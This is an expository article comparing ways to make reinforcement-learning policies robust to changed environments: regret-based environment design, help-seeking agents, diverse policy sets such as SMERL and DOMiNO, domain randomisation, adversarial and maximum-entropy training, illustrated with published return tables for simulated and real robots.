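An adversary chooses environments in which the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of these environments it later encounters. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which environment it is in.

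The same criterion can choose from a finished set. Suppose two policies have these returns in three rehearsed mazes, with regret measured against the better of the two:

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Almost impossible maze | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner policy | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Cheese policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

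If we pick the policy whose lowest return is highest, we get the corner policy, because it does very slightly better in a maze where both policies nearly always fail. If we instead pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest, we get the cheese policy.

In the experiment with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of the underlying mazes separated the goals, whereas domain randomisation needed about 10%. The most advanced method succeeded in all three environments even when the share was one in 100,000, but it used exact regrets, which the researchers computed by solving every maze.

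If the best achievable return in a maze cannot be computed exactly, the method has to estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has had there. If the agent has never done well in that maze, the estimate is too low, and the maze wrongly appears to offer little room for improvement. In a harder environment with keys and chests, the most advanced method did worse than domain randomisation when it relied on such estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the designers can generate the relevant situations and that the reward is correct in them. If none of the original training mazes separates the goals, practising them more often cannot help, but a method that also edits mazes can still succeed if its edits produce mazes that do.

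### Asking for help

When conditions look unfamiliar, the agent can request help from a supervisor instead of relying on its own ranking. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Their agent trained with the coin always at the far right and then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. When it requested help, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the action.

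The researchers tried five rules for having the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They also tried a detector for unusual observations, applied either to the raw image or to the agent's internal features. The agent collected more coins with every method than it did alone, but no method was clearly better than asking for help at random moments.

With the rules based on uncertainty, the agent usually asked too late, after it had jumped over the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Random requests were more useful because many came before the mistake.

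To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the changed levels, which would not be possible for an unknown change. Both did better than the helper playing alone. The rule that took the screen as input called the helper 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that took only the agent's internal features as input called the helper 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It seemed to call the helper near ledges instead, which suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all.

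A selector that relies on its policies' confidence could have the same blind spot. If every policy has learned to ignore the coin, they may all be confident as they run past it. A separate detector that sees the raw observations can detect the difference. The one in this experiment barely beat the uncertainty rules, though, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

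## A worked example with five policies

Kumar and colleagues published the return of each of SMERL's five policies on three simulated robots, which shows where selection helped and where it could not. HalfCheetah has to reach a goal 3 units ahead. The one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker have to move forward at a target speed. The tests either put an obstacle in the robot's way or push one of its joints from time step 10 to 15.

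All the figures come from one training seed, and Kumar and colleagues do not say how many episodes they averaged for each figure. The highest figure in a row may therefore be partly luck. The policies are numbered separately for each robot, so Hopper's policy 5 does not correspond to Walker's policy 5.

### Three outcomes

These rows are for HalfCheetah and Hopper, with the best return in each row in bold:

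| Robot | Change | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | None | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | **−72.3** |
| HalfCheetah | Obstacle, height 0.5 | −83.2 | −87.3 | −72.9 | −78.2 | **−68.5** |
| Hopper | None | **663.9** | 658.0 | 612.6 | 630.0 | 630.8 |
| Hopper | Force 90 | 191.0 | 547.1 | 632.8 | 605.4 | **635.2** |

On HalfCheetah with obstacles, policy 5 is best in training and at all five obstacle heights, so five trial episodes could at most confirm a choice based on training returns. The obstacle hardly seems to matter, since policy 5 does slightly better with the highest one than with none. Policy 3 appears to improve by 60 points, but the obstacle is unlikely to be the reason. Its training return of −133.1 may have been an unlucky result.

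On Hopper with a push of force 90, selecting the right policy makes a large difference. Policy 1, which did best in training, falls to 191.0, while policy 5 earns 635.2, about as much as it did without the push. A little noise in the selection would do little harm, because policies 3 and 4 come within 30 points of policy 5. Even a policy picked at random would earn 522 on average.

On Walker, selection can do little against the strongest push in the table:

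| Force on Walker | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **894.2** | 854.6 | 793.8 | 853.5 | 856.3 |
| 10 | **890.7** | 850.3 | 825.3 | 874.5 | 849.8 |
| 30 | **884.0** | 810.1 | 383.5 | 243.4 | 837.5 |
| 50 | **787.6** | 19.4 | 380.9 | 656.1 | 185.0 |
| 70 | 474.8 | **513.9** | 27.6 | 54.7 | 6.4 |
| 90 | 34.6 | 39.0 | 30.0 | **122.2** | 2.7 |

At force 90, the best policy earns a return of 122.2, which is 14% of the best training return. A perfect selection rule would earn 87.6 more than the policy that did best in training, but the robot would still fail.

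Kumar and colleagues attribute such declines to the near-optimality condition, because the policy that copes best with a push performs worse in the training environment as the push gets stronger. If they are right, SMERL's threshold may have kept the necessary policy out of the set. But there may also be no policy that can stay upright at force 90. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct, but training a new policy directly under that push might.

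### The cost of trusting the training return

Someone who cannot run trials might deploy the policy with the best training return. If the published figures are taken as true expected returns, the selection gap is the row's best return minus the return of that training favourite:

| Robot and change | Training favourite's return | Best return in the set | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, obstacle 0.5 | −68.5 (policy 5) | −68.5 (policy 5) | 0 |
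| HalfCheetah, force 300 | −424.1 (policy 5) | −222.7 (policy 1) | 201.4 |
| HalfCheetah, force 500 | −669.5 (policy 5) | −283.7 (policy 3) | 385.8 |
| HalfCheetah, force 900 | −1,282.5 (policy 5) | −1,238.3 (policy 2) | 44.2 |
| Hopper, obstacle 0.3 | 514.1 (policy 1) | 631.5 (policy 4) | 117.4 |
| Hopper, force 90 | 191.0 (policy 1) | 635.2 (policy 5) | 444.2 |
| Walker, obstacle 0.4 | 500.4 (policy 1) | 613.5 (policy 4) | 113.1 |
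| Walker, force 50 | 787.6 (policy 1) | 787.6 (policy 1) | 0 |
| Walker, force 70 | 474.8 (policy 1) | 513.9 (policy 2) | 39.1 |
| Walker, force 90 | 34.6 (policy 1) | 122.2 (policy 4) | 87.6 |

The six published tables cover 30 combinations of robot and perturbation, and the policy with the highest training return is still the best in 16 of them. Choosing at random would pick the best policy in about 6, so training return is a much better guide than chance. But when the policy it favours is not the best, the loss in return can be large, and it is no smaller where the alternatives are good. The largest loss is on Hopper, in a case where three other policies still earn over 600.

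A gap can be small because every policy fails. At force 900, the gap is only 44.2, and all five policies score between −1,238 and −1,425. A robot that stood at the start for all 500 steps would score −1,500, because HalfCheetah's reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal.

Noise tends to exaggerate these gaps, because luck inflates the best result in a row but not, on average, the training favourite's.

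### A winner at one force can fail at another

Someone who tested the Walker policies at a push force of 70 would choose policy 2, which earns 513.9. At the weaker force of 50, policy 2 earns 19.4 and policy 1 earns 787.6, so keeping policy 2 would give 768.2 less reward than switching to policy 1.

Policy 1 is the safer choice unless the force is almost certain to be 70. Its return is 39.1 lower than policy 2's if the force is 70 and 768.2 higher if the force is 50. If these are the only two possible forces, policy 2 has the higher expected return only when the chance of force 70 is above 95%.

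Policy 4 also copes better with a strong push than with a weaker one, with a return of 243.4 at force 30 and 656.1 at force 50. This seems odd, and the way the task scores a fall may partly explain it. In the standard version of the task, described on the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, the robot earns a point for each time step it stays upright and more for forward speed, and the episode ends when it falls. A return of 19.4 therefore suggests a fall soon after the push, while a robot that recovers can earn several hundred points. A small difference in the robot's posture when the push arrives could determine whether it falls or recovers.

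The starting position and speed also vary slightly at random in the standard version, so the same policy might fall in one episode and recover in the next. If the published figures average only a few episodes, the gap between policy 2's 19.4 and 513.9 could be partly due to chance rather than a different risk of falling. Repeated runs at forces of 50, 60 and 70 would help show whether policy 2 has a weak spot around 50.

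Average returns can also hide falls. Policy 1's average of 474.8 at force 70 could mean that the robot always walks slowly after the push. It could also mean that the robot completes 55% of its walks with a return of 850 and falls in the other 45% with a return of 20. The first behavior might be acceptable near people, but the second would not be.

### Mean, worst case and regret

If the force is unknown and no trials are possible, someone has to choose one policy for the whole range. Different criteria then pick different policies. In this table, regret is the shortfall from the best of the five policies at the same force, and the last column counts the forces at which a policy keeps at least 70% of the best training return, or about 626:

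| Walker policy | Mean return | Worst return | Largest regret | Forces with at least 626 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **661** | 34.6 | **87.6** | **4** |
| 2 | 515 | 19.4 | 768.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 407 | 27.6 | 500.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 467 | **54.7** | 640.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 456 | 2.7 | 602.6 | 3 |

Policy 1 has the highest mean return, while policy 4 has the highest worst-case return. Policy 4's worst-case return is 20.1 points higher than policy 1's, but both returns amount to failure. Policy 4 also scores 640.6 points lower than policy 1 at force 30 and 420.1 points lower at force 70.

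The worst-case rule went wrong in the same way with the mouse and the almost impossible maze. Minimax regret picks policy 1 here, which again avoids the mistake. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that a scenario impossible for every policy gives them all zero regret, so it cannot influence the choice. Force 90 on Walker is close to such a scenario, since the largest regret there is 119.5, compared with 768.2 at force 50.

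The mean also has a weakness, because it can favor a policy that fails in some environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) give an example in which one policy earns 75 in each of five environments, while every rival earns 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. The rivals have the higher mean, 80. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret avoids both mistakes if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible and if returns fall into two well-separated groups, successes and failures. Walker's returns, which include 185, 243, 381, 475, 514 and 656, don't separate so cleanly, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although minimax regret still picks policy 1.

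The worst-case choice depends entirely on the last row, force 90. Without it, policy 1's worst return is 474.8 and no other policy's is above 54.7, so policy 1 would be the choice by worst case as well as by mean. Kumar and colleagues tested pushes of up to 190 on Walker but published individual returns only up to 90. A row for force 190 might well change the worst-case choice again, to whichever policy failed slightly less badly. The choice by mean is much more stable. With the other five forces equally likely, policy 4 would overtake policy 1 only if force 90 made up more than about 74% of cases.

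The mean and the worst case can also disagree in water management. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compared 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply across 125 climate scenarios. The two criteria agreed on the better plan in only 41% of pairs, because many plans tied at zero reliability in the worst scenario. For flood damage along a simulated Dutch river, they agreed in 98% of pairs. On Walker, they agree in 6 of the 10 pairs of policies.

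McPhail and colleagues recommend using a threshold criterion when the system must meet a fixed requirement, such as supplying enough water, and giving bad scenarios more weight when failure would be severe. For a robot that must not fall, the proportion of episodes without a fall would be a better criterion than any column in the table above. If the threshold is raised from 70% to 90% of the best training return, policies 1, 2 and 5 tie, each meeting it at three forces.

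A threshold can also describe the whole set. *AutoQD* counts how many policies stay above 70% or 90% of the best training return after each change. At the 70% threshold, Walker has five such policies at forces 0 and 10, three at 30, two at 50 and none at 70 or 90. The count reaches zero before the set's best return collapses completely.

On Hopper under force, this weighing is unnecessary because policy 5 has the highest mean (631), the highest worst-case return (629.7) and the smallest maximum regret (41.4). Deploying it permanently would lose 33.1 points, or 5%, when nothing pushes the robot, but would make trials unnecessary at every force in the table. Training returns alone would not have identified policy 5, though, because policies 1 and 2 both had higher ones.

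### How much one seed can show

Training the five policies again with another seed could produce a quite different table. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that in continuous control, a single update to a policy's parameters can lead to a wide range of returns. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) measured this spread by updating trained policies with different batches of data. With PPO, the standard deviation of returns after an update was 799 on Walker2D and 234 on Hopper. These figures do not apply directly to Kumar and colleagues' policies, which were trained with a different algorithm in a different simulator, but they are a reason to be more cautious about the Walker table than the Hopper one.

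Using several seeds means repeating the whole procedure of training five policies, selecting one, and testing it. Averaging policy 1's returns across seeds would not help, because "policy 1" would be a different behaviour each time. Kumar and colleagues repeat the procedure with three seeds for their main comparison, and run each selected policy five more times.

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) evaluates policies more strictly. It tests each policy in 30 episodes at every perturbation setting, repeats the training 10 times, and reports both the mean and the worst case. Testing five policies at six forces this way would take 900 episodes per training run, which is feasible in simulation.

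### Reading a table of this kind

The order of the checks matters, because an early one can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. **Look at the best return in each row.** If even that is too low for the task, as on Walker at force 90, no selection rule will help. The next step is to train a policy under that perturbation.
2. **Compare the training favourite with the row's best.** If the difference is too small to matter, keep the favourite and save the trials.
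3. **Run both policies again.** If another policy seems much better, new episodes will show whether its lead was luck. Count falls as well as averaging returns.
4. **Check the neighbouring rows.** A policy that wins at force 70 and collapses at force 50 is suitable only if the force is known almost exactly. Where returns jump between rows, test the forces in between.
5. **Choose a criterion that fits the harm.** Decide whether the mean, the largest regret or the rate of falls matters most before seeing which policy it favours. Then remove the most extreme row and see whether the choice changes.
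6. **Repeat the procedure with new training seeds.** Use perturbations that played no part in the choice, and report the selected policy's return each time.

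## Judging the result against a single robust policy

Learning several policies and selecting among them is worth the extra effort only if it beats a single policy trained to withstand change. In principle the set has the advantage. If it may hold only one policy, the max-min-max objective reduces to

max over π of [ min over M′ of R(π, M′) ]

which is the standard worst-case objective for a single policy. The best set therefore has a worst case at least as good as the best single policy's, as long as the selection rule always finds the right member.

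A single policy can also contain alternatives. If an agent at a fork in the forest can see whether a fallen tree blocks route A, one policy can take A when it is clear and B when it is blocked. That policy needs no trials after the change, but its training must have included fallen trees. A set of policies can be learned in the undisturbed forest, but the agent then needs trials after the change to find one that works.

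### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an ordinary policy has a return of 400 after a change, and the policy selected from a diverse set of ten has 700. Diversity may account for only part of the difference. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward would also vary a little, and trying them all might turn up one with a return of 500. The improvement then splits into two factors:

700 / 400 = (500 / 400) × (700 / 500) = 1.25 × 1.40

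The first factor comes from having ten candidate policies and trials to compare them, and the second comes from the diversity reward. To separate the two, an experiment must include a set of policies trained without that reward and give it the same number of trials.

Even a factor of 1.40 does not show that the set is better than a single robust policy, because a policy trained under varied conditions might have a return of 750. The comparison therefore needs a strong robust policy as well as an ordinary one. The robust policy should have the same amount of training data as the whole set, including any data used for a baseline. It should also have access to the trial episodes, for example to continue training. The researchers should not have used the test perturbations to choose any method's settings.

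### SMERL against ordinary and adversarial training

Kumar and colleagues met several of these requirements. They tested three simulated robots with obstacles, forces and motor failures, and trained each method with three seeds. One of the methods they compared was RARL, which trains a single policy against an adversary that pushes the robot.

| Competitor | Policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | SMERL did as well or better on every robot and kind of change |
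| SAC without a diversity reward | 5 | SMERL did as well or better on every robot and kind of change |
| SAC plus the DIAYN reward | 5 | Beat SMERL on Walker with motor failures and partly on Walker with obstacles; elsewhere comparable or worse |
| RARL | 1 | Beat the single SAC policy under forces and motor failures, but did worse than it with obstacles |

Five plain SAC policies did better than one in every test except HalfCheetah with obstacles, so some of SMERL's lead over a single policy comes from having more candidates and trials. Its lead over the five plain policies is better evidence that diversity helps. With only three seeds, small differences mean little, and the bands on the published graphs extend just half a standard deviation either side of the mean. Under the largest perturbations, every method failed on most tests.

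RARL trained for five times as many steps as the other methods because it needed more data to match SAC in the undisturbed environment. Otherwise, the comparison favours SMERL. RARL had no trials after the environment changed, and it used TRPO, an older training algorithm than SMERL's SAC. A performance gap between RARL and SMERL could reflect the algorithm as much as the choice between one policy and several. RARL's adversary applied forces to the robot's torso and feet, which may explain why RARL coped better with forces than with obstacles.

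RARL, SMERL and SAC plus DIAYN all got their settings from the HalfCheetah obstacle test. That treats the three methods alike, but the results on that test therefore do not measure how well they handle an unforeseen change. The results for forces, motor failures and the other two robots are a better measure of this.

### DOMiNO and the archive methods

The DOMiNO experiments have better statistics. Zahavy and colleagues trained with 20 seeds, chose their settings without using the changed environments, and included a set of ten policies trained only to maximise the task reward. They applied five kinds of change, including motor failures, to a simulated walker while it stood or walked.

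Under small perturbations, DOMiNO did about as well as a single policy trained with the same algorithm. Under larger ones, its return was 1.5 to 2 times as high. The single policy was nearly optimal before the change, so poor training does not explain the gap. But the ratio does not show whether DOMiNO's return was good, since a rise from 50 to 100 might still be a failure. The ratio also combines the benefit of diversity with that of 100 trial episodes, which the single policy did not get. Comparing DOMiNO with the set of ten policies without diversity would control for the trials, but the factor of 1.5 to 2 does not come from that comparison. The experiment included no policy trained for robustness.

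Chalumeau and colleagues made larger changes, varying gravity and, separately, the strength of all the motors in one leg over 20 values each on three robots. When the change was below 50%, the two archive methods that use policy gradients matched the reinforcement-learning methods, while the two that rely on mutation alone did worse on every task. The archive methods did better under severe changes. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its return, while the reinforcement-learning methods lost at least 60%. An archive method did best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases.

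Those results compare ways of building a set of policies, and again no method trained a single policy for robustness. The archive methods also used far more simulation steps, which could instead have been used to train one policy under varied gravity.

### Training one policy under varied conditions

Domain randomisation maximises a single policy's average return over a distribution P of training environments:

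max over π of E[R(π, M)], with M drawn from P

A policy can learn a different response to each set of conditions if it can sense them; otherwise it has to learn behaviour that works reasonably well in all of them.

The average gives rare failures little weight. Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of training environments and lowers the score by 500 points. A cautious gait that avoids this loss but earns 10 points less in the other environments gains 5 points on average and loses 9.9, so training favours the riskier gait.

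Engineers also have to choose the ranges. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) lists typical ones: friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, motor strength from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal, a payload of up to 5 kilograms, and gravity from 9.41 to 10.21 metres per second squared. This gravity range stays within about 4% of normal, whereas Chalumeau and colleagues divided gravity by four. Success within ranges like these is weak evidence that a policy can cope with a failed leg. Likewise, an archive that copes with a failed leg may still struggle with ordinary differences between a simulator and a real robot.

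Physical robots provide good evidence that robust training can handle those ordinary differences. *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) describes a policy trained with sensor noise, delays and random pushes, then deployed on a Unitree B1 without using cameras. The robot crawled under low spaces, opened doors and dug up the ground on concrete, grass and loose dirt. These skills are for different tasks rather than alternative ways of doing the same task, and nobody had to select a gait for each surface.

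*HuMBLE* (2026) gives an example of randomisation ranges that left something out. The developers had randomised the robot's masses, joint friction and other properties, but in the first trials on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, its ankles were too stiff. They added rough ground to the simulation to correct this. Such a repair works well when the failure is mild and someone can retrain the policy, but it can't help a robot that breaks a leg far from its engineers.

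How a policy uses its training conditions also matters. *CARO* (2026) compares several ways for a four-legged robot's policy to adapt while it walks. It trains every method on flat ground with the same randomisation ranges, reward and extra training information, then tests them on new combinations of payload and terrain, including slopes and stepping stones. A comparison between a policy set and a single policy should match the training in the same way. Otherwise, a gain from a broader range of training conditions could be mistaken for the benefit of a better method.

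### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training, as in RARL, trains the policy against an adversary that tries to minimise its return, instead of optimising an average. As in minimax-regret training, the adversary concentrates on the policy's current weaknesses, so the policy gets more practice in rare conditions than under domain randomisation. But the adversary can only do what the designers allow. The policy learns little if the adversary is too weak, and may become overcautious or fail to learn the task if it is too strong.

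Distributionally robust training sets the adversary's limits mathematically. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025), the agent starts from a reference model of what each action does and assumes that the true distribution of next states lies within a distance ε of it. It then learns action values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = min over P of E[r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)]

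where P ranges over the distributions within that distance, and s′ is a next state drawn from P.

Suppose a step should land the robot on firm ground worth 10, and the only other place it can land is an edge 1 metre away, worth 0. Here, the distance between two distributions is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one into the other. If ε limits this distance to 0.1 metres, at most 10% of the probability can move to the edge, so the step's worst-case value is 9. Another step is worth only 9.5 but lands 4 metres from the edge. At most 2.5% of the probability can move that far, so its worst-case value is about 9.26, and the agent prefers it.

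The calculation assumes that the worst case at one state and action is independent of the worst case at any other. The worst-case floor can therefore be slippery wherever the robot needs grip and sticky wherever it needs to slide. Real floors are not like that, so the policy may be more cautious than necessary. Dropping the independence assumption makes the problem computationally hard in general.

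Lu and colleagues prove error bounds for their method when each update is sufficiently accurate, but they do not prove that the neural-network version's updates are that accurate. They tested it on a toy problem and on portfolio decisions with US stock data, so its value for a damaged robot remains unknown.

### How random actions can help

SAC and other maximum-entropy methods reward a policy for randomness as well as for doing the task:

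max over π of E[Σ (r + αH(π(· | s)))]

Here H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action and α is its weight. A policy trained this way may use several routes, so a new obstacle blocks it in only some episodes.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give this intuition a mathematical form. To be robust for a positive reward r over T steps, with α = 1, the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward:

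r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a)

The logarithm penalises very low rewards. Two steps with rewards of 1 and 9 have the same total as two with rewards of 5, but their logarithms add up to 2.2 instead of 3.2. The second term favours states where the outcome of an action is unpredictable. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, this term is constant and can be ignored. Otherwise, the agent needs a good model of the dynamics to compute it.

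Let J be the policy's maximum-entropy return under r̄ in the training environment. Then

worst-case return ≥ T × exp(J)

for every change within a certain distance ε of the training dynamics. This distance adds up, over the states that the policy visits,

log Σ p(s′ | s, a) / p̃(s′ | s, a)

where p and p̃ are the old and new transition probabilities and the sum runs over actions and next states. The limit ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a larger allowance.

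If a fallen tree makes a step impossible, p̃ is zero where p was not, so the distance is infinite and the guarantee fails for any policy that ever reaches the tree. Even small changes can fall outside the limit. In an environment with two actions and deterministic dynamics, the unchanged dynamics have a distance of T log 2, because the ratio is 1 for each action. There, ε equals T times the policy's entropy, so it reaches T log 2 only if the policy chooses each action with equal probability at every step. For any other policy, the bound does not cover the training environment itself. Eysenbach and Levine also warn that their range of changes may not match the ranges that other robust methods use.

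Their experiments are more persuasive. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy always used one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy often went around it. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that. When the researchers changed body masses, the method with a large α was at least competitive with two adversarial methods. A small α was not enough when the puck moved during an episode.

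*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves an earlier, seemingly more general result: for any set of possible rewards, some training reward makes the maximum-entropy policy optimal in the worst case. However, that training reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

Suppose three routes are equally good and a tree blocks one. A policy that picks a route at random in each episode needs no trials, but it keeps failing in a third of its episodes. A selection rule that tries each route once fails once and then always uses a route that works. The random policy is a sensible choice for a single attempt, but selection is far better over 100 attempts.

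Kumar and colleagues compared SMERL with a maximum-entropy policy trained by SAC, but they removed the randomness during testing by always taking the average action. They report that this did not reduce any method's performance. Their comparison is therefore with a deterministic version of the SAC policy rather than one that varies its route.

### Policy subspaces and averaged policies

Some methods fall between training one policy and selecting from a separate set. Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, train a continuous range of policies. In the simplest version of the idea, the range is a line between two sets of network parameters:

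θ(c) = (1 − c)θ₁ + cθ₂

Every c between 0 and 1 gives a different policy. Mixing the parameters of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that does not work, so training has to make every mixture perform the task. After the environment changes, the agent can try several values of c and keep the best. Kumar and colleagues propose a continuous z for much the same reason: it would avoid fixing the number of policies in advance.

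Gaya and colleagues found their method competitive with other approaches across many environments, without the extra components and tuning those approaches needed. But a continuous range of policies doesn't remove the coverage gap, because all the policies in it may share a weakness. The agent also still needs trials to choose among them.

Averaging policies requires no trials. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train one agent and then teach several student networks to imitate it. They deploy the average of the students' outputs. Averaging is safer here than with diverse policies because the students imitate the same behaviour and mostly agree in familiar situations. Their errors in unfamiliar situations partly cancel out.

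Under strict assumptions, including infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in training, the loss of return in new situations is at most

C × (κA + B/√N)

where N is the number of students, A, B and C are constants, and κ measures how far the new situations can be from the training ones. More students shrink only the second term.

In one test, a robot arm trained with its shoulder at four positions around a target, 90 degrees apart, and then had to reach the target from any position. The test return was 0.78 with one student, 0.86 with ten and 0.98 with 100, compared with 1.17 in training. Changing the number of training positions had a larger effect. For rotations, κ is 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the largest possible angle to the nearest training position:

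| Training positions | Largest angle | κ | Test return, one student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.11 |

One student trained at eight positions did better than 100 trained at four. Averaging students is still useful when new training environments are unavailable. In a grid world with four rooms, ten students that learned from varied starting points did significantly better in new layouts than the original agent, using about 12% more environment steps. Weltevrede and colleagues tested new layouts and positions, not broken motors or altered friction, and their students might all copy a gait that fails after such changes.

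### A comparison on a physical robot

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) compared a large set of skills with a single policy on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree A1. The method, URSA, learns directly on the robot from five hours of experience, with a constraint that discourages falls. It trains one network to produce many gaits and keeps a collection of 4,096 skill inputs. After the robot is damaged, URSA searches for a good gait with Cully and colleagues' Bayesian optimisation method. The single policy came from DayDreamer, which uses the same kind of learned dynamics model but does not encourage varied gaits.

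URSA did better than DayDreamer in three of five damage tests on the real robot. In one run with a disabled leg, URSA recovered within eight trials. It also had a higher return before any damage, so its lead afterwards reflects a better starting point as well as selection. Grillotti and colleagues ran each method only twice. If they were equally good, both URSA runs would beat both DayDreamer runs by chance one time in six.

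The simulated tests used five runs and added DOMiNiC, a method with eight skills and a near-optimality constraint like DOMiNO's. URSA did best in five of nine cases. It beat both competitors when an upper-leg joint failed, but DOMiNiC did better under more severe damage, such as the loss of a whole leg. These severe cases are evidence against the idea that bigger changes always favour larger and less restricted sets of skills. Grillotti and colleagues attribute part of URSA's weakness to the shared network, because many of its gaits rely on the same legs.

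DayDreamer was a single policy that was not trained to be robust. A domain-randomised policy, tested on the same robot with the same damage and trial time, would have been a stronger baseline. Such a policy might need a simulator, which URSA does not, so the fairest test would also count the work of building the simulator.

### Choosing an approach and combining them

A single robust policy is the natural choice when engineers can foresee and simulate the likely changes, the robot can sense the conditions, and it has to work on the first attempt. Selecting among diverse policies is more useful when the change is hard to foresee, the task allows several different solutions, and a few failed attempts are acceptable.

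The comparison also depends on how long the new conditions last. Suppose a robust policy has a return of 600 per episode after a change. A set of five skills contains one with a return of 800, but the five trials to find it average 300 each. The trials therefore return 5 × (600 − 300) = 1,500 less than the robust policy would have over the same episodes. The selected skill then gains 200 per episode over the robust policy, so it makes up the loss in its eighth episode. If conditions change again every ten episodes, including the trials, the robust policy has the higher total return.

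The robust policy can also be a member of the set. The robot then uses it by default, tries the other policies only if its return drops too far, and goes back to it if those trials go badly.

Another combination is to train every skill under mild domain randomisation and rely on diversity for larger changes. The near-optimality threshold would then apply to each skill's average return over the randomised environments. Suppose the threshold is 810. One skill has a return of 900 normally and 300 with a payload, and another has 850 and 800. Both skills meet the threshold under normal conditions, but if the two conditions are equally common, only the second meets it on average, with a return of 825. This removes a fragile skill, but that skill might have been the only gait that would work with a broken leg. Randomisation also needs more data per skill, so the set may have to be smaller.

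Neither a fixed set of policies nor a fixed robust policy can exploit a change that makes an entirely new solution possible, so the agent has to keep learning. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents to avoid lava and then made the lava safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. The agents found it with some exploration methods but never with others. In another test, a simulated walker's thigh suddenly grew longer, and DIAYN was one of the two methods that adapted best through further training. A diverse set could therefore serve as a starting point for learning as well as a list to choose from, if the robot has time for both.
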